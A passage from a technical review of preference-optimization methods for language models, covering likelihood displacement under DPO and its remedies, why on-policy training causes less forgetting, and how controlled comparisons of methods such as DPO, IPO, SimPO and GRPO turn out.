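In DPO and IPO, the two strengths are always equal, so d_w/d_l is 1. In the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3, so DPO is just below it. Chen and colleagues propose *reward calibration*, which rescales the two strengths so that their ratio is ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, which is 2 in this example. The preferred response then rises by 0.57 units instead of falling by 0.2, and the rejected one falls by 1.13 instead of 2.8, but the margin grows by only 1.7 units instead of 2.6.

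The condition covers only one small step on one pair, without the effects of other pairs, and doesn't determine which unlabelled responses gain or lose probability. In experiments with several models, calibrated runs still stayed in the band more often. Calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4% for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.8% to 45.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. The uncalibrated Mistral run had scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would score. Mistral's large gain therefore reflects recovery from a failed run more than improvement on a successful one.

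### Which remedies change the optimum

Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia 410M. Their own, Gate-DPO, shrinks the rejected response's term in the loss once that response has become very unlikely. The table gives changes in nats from the supervised model:

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
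| DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term on a schedule | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO, which ties log-ratios to fixed targets | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level version | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same margin, but the log-probability of unrelated responses fell more than five times as much under IPO as under Gate-DPO. The model given extra supervised training also reached nearly the same margin, but the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 12 nats.

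Most of these methods change the optimum as well as the training path. IPO and Cal-DPO set different targets, and extra supervised training changes the reference. Gate-DPO and DPO-Shift weight the two log-ratios unequally, so their losses no longer depend on the margin alone. *ACPO* does this too, reducing the weight on the rejected response to as little as zero once the margin reaches a target that grows with response length.

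A common remedy is to add a supervised loss on the preferred response. When each pair has only one label, many different policies can bring DPO's loss close to zero, and the added term favours those that produce the preferred response. When labels conflict, the term moves the optimum towards the responses most often labelled as preferred. In a toy problem in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO sent the probabilities of both responses to zero, and adding the term prevented this. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also found little decline in the probability of preferred responses with such a term, but it included no run without the term for comparison.

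The term protects the probability of one labelled response but doesn't protect everything else the model might write. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, it stopped refusal rates from falling but raised them less than filtering the data did. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that it reduced reward accuracy more than other methods did. In *ECHO* (2026), it did not prevent a collapse of the model's vocabulary, which the paper attributes to a shared offset in the final hidden state.

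Two remedies come closer to changing only the path training takes. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but compute its gradient after slightly perturbing the weights of the output layer. They show theoretically that a perturbation of the right sign counteracts squeezing. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, the method raised the probability of preferred responses and kept the most likely response from gaining probability. The method minimizes the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights, so its optimum can differ slightly from DPO's.

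Reward calibration also leaves the value of the loss unchanged and rescales only its gradients. If the scaling is exact for each pair, opposite labels on the same pair produce exactly opposite updates. A policy that matches the raters' choices therefore remains a resting point. Chen and colleagues, however, use running averages over many pairs to reduce noise, so opposite labels no longer cancel exactly and the resting point shifts somewhat when raters disagree.

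Filtering by CHES score changes the training data, but the ideal optimum stays the same if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the remaining pairs still cover the responses. Discarding 95% of a dataset makes that coverage harder to maintain.

### Whether the objective is at fault

Pipano and colleagues argue that displacement is already present in an optimum that DPO allows. They consider a version of the RLHF objective that penalizes changes only to responses in the dataset, and prove that it leads to the same DPO loss as the usual objective. Suppose some unlabelled response has a reward R at least as high as every labelled one. At the optimum of the modified objective, a labelled response with reward r then has its reference probability multiplied by

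exp(−1 − (R − r)/β)

Every labelled response, including the preferred one, therefore falls to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. For example, with β = 1, the log-probability of a preferred response with reward 2 below R falls by 3 nats, and that of a rejected response with reward 4 below R falls by 5 nats, as in the last row of this section's first table. The assumption about R is mild, since a prompt usually has only two labelled responses and a vast number of unlabelled ones.

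This is a good reason not to blame displacement on the optimizer alone. On finite data, the DPO loss can't distinguish the modified objective from the usual one, whatever the optimizer. But the loss also allows policies in which the preferred response rises, so the proof shows only that displacement is possible. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers optimal solutions but not training dynamics.

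The training path also matters because the same loss can raise or lower the probability of preferred responses. That probability rose when Razin and colleagues trained on pairs with low CHES scores, and in some runs it rose early and fell later. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes squeezing to gradients that are not restrained enough, from rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart, and not to an inherent flaw in preference optimization.

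Where the lost probability goes is further evidence that the training path matters. At the optimum of the modified objective, it would all go to the unlabelled responses with the highest reward. In the experiments, it often went to whatever already had the highest probability under the model, or to tokens such as "Yes" that happened to lie in the direction of the update. The gaps in the objective explain why the probability of a preferred response can fall, but they don't predict where that probability went in the experiments.

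Changing the objective can still help. Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one whose minimum doesn't favour lowering the probability of labelled responses. Preferred responses still became less likely, but by less than with the KL penalty, and only 4.21% of those that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so in every later one. Their condition on the penalty is necessary for preventing displacement at the optimum, but they have not proved it sufficient.

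Training for longer does not reliably fix displacement. If the data covered every response and raters sometimes disagreed, the loss would have a unique optimum, and a flexible enough policy could eventually recover as it approached that optimum. But the loss has no such optimum when each pair has one label and most responses are unlabelled.

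## On-policy training and distance from the starting model

DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody labelled, and training on a fixed dataset doesn't correct this. On-policy training can correct it, because a bad response lowers the reward once it becomes common. The source of the training responses may also affect how far a policy moves from the reference for a given gain. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which don't share an optimum. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to reproduce example responses, while in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, any policy that always earns the reward is optimal.

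### Gains on one task and losses on others

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They then measured *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities, on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between new-task accuracy and forgetting. GRPO improved accuracy on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with a lot of forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

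The researchers studied what predicts forgetting on a task small enough to train to convergence. They first trained a small network to label images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so any even digit was acceptable for an image of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

Forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digit images, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one curve fitted both training methods. Reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, forward KL on the new task explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues call the relationship between forward KL and forgetting an empirical forgetting law.

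Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning both in using the model's own responses and in pushing down incorrect ones. A four-way test on the chemistry task separated these:

| | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Offline | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce trains on the current policy's correct answers and ignores the rest. SimPO is a relative of DPO that compares two responses without a reference policy. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like supervised fine-tuning. At the same accuracy, the on-policy methods had a much lower KL divergence from the starting model. But the offline responses came from other models, so this test can't separate the effect of training on fresh responses from the effect of training on the model's own responses.

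### Which correct policy each method reaches

When a question has several correct answers, two methods can reach the same accuracy at very different distances from the reference. Suppose the reference gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a second correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 60%, and each answer has its own logit. The table shows policies with 90% accuracy:

| Policy | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Reverse KL |
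|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the reference | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.55 |
| Policy gradient | 80% | 10% | 0.61 |
| Supervised training on the second answer only | 8% | 82% | 1.44 |

Policy gradient stays near the minimum because it mostly reinforces answers the policy already gives. Supervised training moves the policy towards the answers in its examples. If the examples contain the two correct answers in the reference's 3:1 ratio, supervised training comes within 0.01 of the minimum, closer than policy gradient does.

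Shenfeld and colleagues found the same ordering in the digit task. They calculated which always-correct distribution of labels was closest to the starting network and drew supervised labels from it. Training on this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also trained a model on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and both had the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

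These two results limit what we can conclude about path-dependence from the comparison. The path of reinforcement learning matters because it determines which of the many distributions that earn full reward the model learns. A model that learns a similar distribution through different training forgets similarly little, at least on these measures.

Shenfeld and colleagues also present a theorem that policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. In the example, that policy is the low-β limit of the tilted family. It gives the two correct answers 75% and 25% of the time and has a reverse KL of 0.92.

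The proof treats training as repeatedly keeping the current policy's correct answers and fitting the policy to them. It assumes right-or-wrong rewards, a finite set of responses, and an exponential family of policies that includes an always-correct one. It also assumes that every fit is exact or that the errors have a finite sum.

The researchers acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. The assumption about errors is also a problem, because a policy-gradient update is only one small step towards the fit. In the example, the errors shrink in proportion to 1/t, so their sum is infinite. With unlimited training, the model trained with policy gradient ends up always giving the first answer, at a reverse KL of 1.20. Even a finite sum wouldn't be enough, because one large error at the first step could change the ratio between the correct answers, and exact fits after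 that would preserve the new ratio.

So the theorem doesn't describe ordinary policy gradient. The example better supports the looser claim that policy gradient stays fairly close to the starting model. In it, always giving the second answer would result in a reverse KL of 2.30.

### How fresh the responses have to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the gains on the target task and average losses on other tasks, in percentage points, were:

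| Method | Instruction-following | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | gain 25.2, loss 27.8 | gain 11.1, loss 38.5 | gain 25.5, loss 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | gain 17.8, loss 7.7 | gain 8.6, loss −0.1 | gain 7.5, loss −0.8 |
| GRPO | gain 18.4, loss 3.4 | gain 14.6, loss −0.2 | gain 60.4, loss −0.5 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. Training with REINFORCE caused little forgetting, even though it doesn't compare responses within a group as GRPO does. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction-following. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data.

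They then varied how fresh the data were. Supervised training on correct responses from the initial model (Self-SFT) still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated new responses at the start of each epoch, it reached the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with mild forgetting or none. Training on responses saved from a GRPO run produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Some of the benefit of on-policy training therefore remains without new samples at every step.

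The Self-SFT result is hard to reconcile with the oracle experiment. The initial model's correct responses to a prompt are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so Self-SFT and the oracle have the same kind of target. Yet Llama 3.2 1B trained with Self-SFT on instruction-following ended at a forward KL of 52 from its starting point, compared with 2.6 for GRPO. If the target alone determined forgetting, Self-SFT should have forgotten very little.

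The likely reason is that the Self-SFT model didn't learn the distribution its data came from. It trained for two passes on at most five responses per prompt, so it could learn those particular responses as well as the pattern behind them. A model trained on a small sample can end up far from the reference even when the distribution that produced the sample is close to it.

Chen and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting with a simulation in which a policy has one probability peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Training the policy on its own samples moved the second peak and barely changed the first. When the policy had only one peak, this training caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training did. It also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did. On-policy data can't keep a model close to its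 starting point if every good solution is far away.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of these experiments with different learning rates and batch sizes. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge, where supervised fine-tuning had caused the most forgetting, they found supervised settings that matched GRPO's accuracy with essentially no forgetting. For Qwen 2.5 7B trained on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points and reduced forgetting on the other tasks by 9.27 points.

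They also tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen an example answer guides the model on its own responses. SDFT could also cause severe forgetting, but it was safe over a wider range of learning rates. When the researchers tuned both methods for gain and retention, the results were close on chemistry and tool use. On US bar exam questions, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3.

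On-policy data still helped on one of the three tasks, but much of the gap in earlier experiments came from settings that developers can change. Stopping sooner is not a substitute for changing those settings. In one run, severe forgetting began so early that Joshi and colleagues conclude fewer epochs would not have prevented it. When two checkpoints have the same accuracy, the learning rate can explain more of the difference between them than the stopping point does.

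How much a model forgets also depends on the example answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, supervised training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own answers were presumably more like the examples.

### How well KL predicts forgetting

Later tests of the forgetting law have given mixed results. *GFT* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning had the largest KL from the starting model and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the starting model and caused less. Chen and colleagues likewise found that GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every comparison they measured. But across all their runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT on general knowledge at a KL of 3.0, but only 6.2 points after supervised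 fine-tuning on instruction-following at a KL of 47.8.

Pooling tasks makes this a harsh test of whether KL predicts forgetting, because longer responses tend to produce a larger KL. But even within a task, a larger KL doesn't always mean more forgetting. For the same Qwen model on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning produced three times the KL of Self-SFT but slightly less forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, although each correlation came from only six models.

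One reason to expect exceptions is that the law uses KL measured on prompts from the new task, while forgetting happens on other prompts. Only the network's shared parameters link the two, and the strength of that link can vary with the task, the model and the optimizer.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) instead proves a bound on forgetting that uses KL on the old task, so it doesn't need any link between the two sets of prompts. The bound is harder to use because it requires old prompts and responses from the old policy, and a general-purpose model has too many earlier abilities to sample them all.

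Sampling on-policy doesn't guarantee a small KL either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses self-distillation, in which a teacher supplies a target for every token of the model's own response. Although the model samples the partial responses, the teacher determines how each one is corrected. Unless the teacher's targets match the closest successful policy at every token, the update moves the model further than necessary.

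### Where the updates fall in the weights

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the published checkpoints it examined, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. Much of this difference comes from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is too coarse to record small changes. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity of the updates disappeared.

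Five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms made visible changes to many of the same weights. In one block of the network, the overlap between runs was 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The updates also tended to fall outside the *principal weights*, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix. Supervised fine-tuning tended to change those weights.

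Zhu and colleagues argue that each on-policy step makes only a small change in KL, and that the structure of the pretrained network then steers the step away from principal weights. Their bound covers single steps, so it doesn't limit how far the model can move over a long run.

One experiment tested the role of the network's structure by rotating some weight matrices and renumbering attention heads in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, without changing the model's outputs. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in the edited layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because renumbering moves each head's weights to new positions, so the overlap by position would fall even if training changed every head exactly as before.

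A second intervention is more convincing. The researchers froze part of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained the rest by reinforcement learning. Training only the non-principal or small weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched the KL curve and final accuracy of full training. When they trained only the principal half, KL rose most slowly and the results were worse. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that targets principal directions, was no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

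The same pattern appeared in Llama-3-8B-Instruct checkpoints trained with DPO and SimPO. Their updates avoided principal weights and barely changed the main directions of the weight matrices. These methods usually train on fixed datasets, so the pattern can't require sampling at every step. The pattern also can't guarantee low forgetting, since SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning in the chemistry experiment.

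### Preference methods and shared targets

Direct evidence about DPO is sparse. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after several kinds of training:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.0% |
| DPO | 94.2% |
| Online GRPO | 93.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.6% |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3% |

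Without on-policy data, DPO preserved accuracy as well as online GRPO did, but offline GRPO did not. However, DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller and about a fortieth as many examples, so it may have moved less from the starting model.

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), online GRPO produced correctly formatted output every time, even with no KL penalty, while DPO failed at low β. GRPO's reward explicitly penalized bad formatting, whereas DPO only learned to prefer one labelled response to another. On-policy sampling let GRPO find and correct its formatting errors, but only because the reward covered them.

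The effect of where responses come from is easier to isolate when every method has the same target. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. The responses came from either the student or the teacher, and the loss was either forward or reverse KL, with the teacher in place of the reference. A student that matched the teacher everywhere would minimize the loss in all four combinations, so the combinations share an optimum, as RLHF and DPO do.

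After 150 steps, the source of the responses had little effect on forgetting. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵, whichever model had written the responses. The learning rate also explained most of the difference in how many weights changed. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting and barely reduced accuracy.

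The students still differed in other ways. Those trained on their own responses did better on a harder version of an arithmetic task, but this advantage didn't reliably survive further reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own responses mostly continued in English, while students trained with the other three combinations of loss and data switched almost entirely to Spanish. The researchers suggest that when the teacher continued a response the student had begun in English, it still gave English words a high probability, so training did little to push these students toward Spanish.

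## What controlled comparisons of methods show

Any comparison of two training methods depends on where each run stops. Researchers can match runs on training steps, computing time, reward, or KL from the reference model, or they can compare each method's best checkpoint. The same two methods can rank differently depending on which of these researchers choose.

In the earlier example, the reference produces three responses 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, policy gradient and DPO on uniformly drawn pairs have the same optimum, so they reach the same expected reward if both run to convergence. After one step with a learning rate of 1, policy gradient has the higher expected reward, at 0.450 compared with 0.422 for DPO. But it has also moved further from the reference, to a KL of 0.018 compared with 0.008 for DPO. When DPO reaches a KL of 0.018, its expected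 reward is 0.464, so DPO does better at equal KL.

Methods can also use different amounts of compute when given equal steps or equal prompts. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares methods that all use 20,000 prompts per iteration. INPO needs 20 judge evaluations per prompt and one stage of policy training, while DENPO needs 16 evaluations and two stages. The paper therefore adds a comparison at nearly equal GPU-hours.

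To isolate the effect of the training path, two runs need the same starting model, data and β, so that they have the same optimum under the usual premises. They should also be compared at equal KL from the reference, so that any difference comes from the direction in which training moved the policy rather than how far it moved. If each method uses its own best β and checkpoint, the comparison shows which method gives the better model, but the methods no longer have the same optimum. Most of the experiments below meet only some of the conditions for isolating the path.

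Comparisons of KL penalties also need to be matched on KL. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a stronger penalty can take more steps to reach a given KL, so a comparison at equal steps would measure that run at an earlier stage. The book also says a stronger penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it did not change the curve of gold reward against KL.

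### Tuned offline methods

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran eight offline methods in one pipeline. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran each method for one epoch on 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, or about 480 steps at 128 pairs per batch. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days, mostly because they swept β and the learning rate separately for each method.

Four of the methods are *pairwise*, meaning that the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The other four are *pointwise*, with one loss term that raises the preferred response's score and a separate term that lowers the rejected one's. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two Llama models:

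| Method | Type | 3B, best run | 8B, best run | 8B, mean of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% |
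| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. At 8B parameters, the other three pairwise methods scored slightly higher than DPO, but the standard errors were about 0.8 points, so the differences could be noise. Of these four methods, ORPO had the highest single score but the lowest average over its best three runs.

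The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is harder to dismiss. At 8B, the weakest pairwise method beat the strongest pointwise one by 3.6 points. Of the 70 possible groups of four from the eight methods, the pairwise group had the largest advantage on each of the four quality measures (p = 1/70, or 0.014). At 3B, it had the largest advantage on only two of the four.

In summarizing Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%, and ASFT's was 87%. The supervised model they started from had a win rate of 36%. In mathematics with Qwen 2.5 14B, pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% and pointwise methods 30.8% to 31.0%, while at 7B the two ranges overlapped.

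Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL from the reference, using the best learning rate for each β. The pairwise methods reached higher win rates for the 8B model, although the confidence intervals overlapped. For the 3B model, the plots showed no clear separation between methods on either instructions or summaries. This is the strongest evidence among the comparisons here that differences between paths can have little effect on win rates.

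The study's results depended on tuning. The original forms of ORPO and ASFT have no β, and adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. In another test, ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in its original one-stage form and 24.1% when run after a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning.

### Similar scores without a shared optimum

The pairwise methods have different optima, so a shared optimum can't explain why they score alike. IPO's optimum differs from DPO's, and the SimPO and ORPO losses contain no reference policy.

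For DPO and IPO, the tuned settings suggest a different explanation, which is that training stopped before convergence. For the 8B model, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, both with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. If 90% of raters agree on a pair, DPO's optimum at this β requires a margin of about 730 nats. IPO's target for each labelled pair is 500 nats. A run of 480 steps very probably ends far short of either. The results also worsened consistently as the learning rate fell from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, as expected if the runs hadn't converged.

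At the start of training, the DPO and IPO gradients both point along the average pair gradient. They stay nearly parallel while the margins are small compared with 1/β. At a margin of 50 nats, for example, a pair's weight in the gradient is still 93% of its initial value under DPO and 90% under IPO. The two gradients differ greatly in size, but Adam largely removes that difference. At these settings, DPO and IPO therefore probably follow almost the same path for the whole run, although with longer training they would diverge towards different optima.

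This argument doesn't apply to SimPO and ORPO, which divide log-probabilities by response length. Their similar scores may come from different policies that happen to win equally often.

### Ranking type and task difficulty

Pairwise and pointwise losses differ in how they treat a prompt's average score. Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise loss treats these scores exactly like 1 and −1, because the gap is the same. At β = 1, ASFT's pointwise loss pushes the rejected score down with a strength of 0.73 and the preferred score up with only 0.05, so it lowers the average as well as widening the gap.

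Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that changing these averages takes up capacity that the model could otherwise use to rank harder pairs. The model has enough capacity for both on an easy task, and it ranks poorly under either kind of loss on a very hard one. A gap between the two kinds of loss should therefore appear only at intermediate difficulty, where they place the 8B instruction-following task.

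They tested this with tiny networks of one to eight hidden units. When all prompts had the same average score, all the losses produced the same accuracy. When average scores differed between prompts, the pairwise losses had a clear advantage at three hidden units and none above four. In the 8B language models, pairwise training also preserved more of the differences between prompts, as the explanation implies. The results for the 3B models were mixed.

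Because methods also differ in other features of the loss, the cleanest test keeps the score fixed and changes only whether the loss uses it pairwise or pointwise. With the score from the AlphaPO method, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% in mathematics at 14B and the pointwise version 29.2%, compared with 29.5% and 29.2% at 7B. These results support the view that ranking type matters, but the explanation based on difficulty came after most of the results, so the language model experiments illustrate that explanation more than they test it.

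### The same settings for every method

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, matched methods on settings instead of tuning each one. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the ranking changed with model size:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO, a variant of GRPO | 58.0% | not tested |
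| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO, which uses unpaired ratings | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO may have done poorly at 1.5B because of its settings. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO on mathematics with 7B and 14B models from the same family, the best β was 20, 200 times the value Li used. The same β has a different effect in SimPO than in DPO, because SimPO multiplies it by an average log-probability per token and DPO multiplies it by a sum over the whole response.

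Formatting explains much of SimPO's lead at 7B. The main scores count an answer only if it follows the required format. With a more flexible scorer, SimPO's accuracy was 4.9 points lower and supervised fine-tuning's was 3.9 points higher, which reduced the gap between them from 9.4 points to less than one.

Li also trained 20 DPO variants at 1.5B, with five random seeds each. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than ordinary DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The five main methods at 1.5B differed by only 0.54 points on harder mathematics problems and 0.47 points on general benchmarks. The choice of method therefore mattered mainly on the training task.

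### Offline and online training

Larger differences appear when some methods generate new responses during training. Three studies in 2024 found an advantage for these online methods. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported that PPO beat the other methods in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared PPO with DPO on the same data and base models. PPO scored an average of 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

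*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing responses.

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their use of a reward model and the source of their responses, so these comparisons can't say which difference matters. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the source of the responses from the loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the current model replaced the one that generated the responses. An automatic checker scored mathematics answers and a reward model scored chat responses. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks:

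| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO, updated every step | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

How fresh the responses were mattered more than whether the method was DPO or GRPO, each of which led on one chat benchmark. The responses didn't need to be completely fresh. In mathematics, updating the generating model every 100 steps gave 58.9%, but this was too unstable for chat.

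Training repeatedly on the same responses could partly explain why the offline model did worse in chat. The researchers used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, with 32 steps per epoch, so a full offline run would go over the same responses about 47 times. They chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from overfitting but doesn't give the offline run any more data.

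### Why learning a reward first can help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) begins with a theorem that RLHF and DPO have the same solution when their reward and policy classes match, so online training should bring no benefit. A reward model also can't add information about human preferences, since it is trained on the same labels as DPO.

In one case, the paper proves that the equivalence extends to the gradient. A simplified version of SPIN, a method that contrasts example answers with the model's own samples, has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning, because the terms from the model's samples average to zero and so add only noise. This result requires no assumption about the policy class.

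The experiments on preferences used the DPO loss throughout, to summarize Reddit posts with Pythia models. For the online runs, a reward model trained on the original preference pairs ranked 25 responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The offline and online runs used the same hyperparameters. GPT-4o preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones at these rates, according to a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*:

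| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline and online DPO from the supervised model took the same number of steps, so extra training doesn't explain the difference in results. But the same number of steps can move the two models different distances from the supervised model, because the best and worst of 25 responses may differ more than the two in an ordinary pair. A comparison at equal KL from the supervised model would have shown whether online training gained more per unit of KL.

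The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The preference data are enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for such a reward. Offline DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more data. This resembles the two-token task for which Shi and colleagues proved that learning the reward first can require far fewer examples.

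Several experiments support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Adding new prompts to nearly triple the number of training examples barely improved online DPO, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from having more samples.

The paper also tested two tasks where writing a summary should be no harder than judging one. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training added only about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A reward model would practically have to memorize the reference summaries to predict this score, and online training didn't help. Another epoch of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the models hadn't reached a ceiling.

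Data coverage could also explain the two-word result. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. An advantage that came from poor coverage would shrink on this test.

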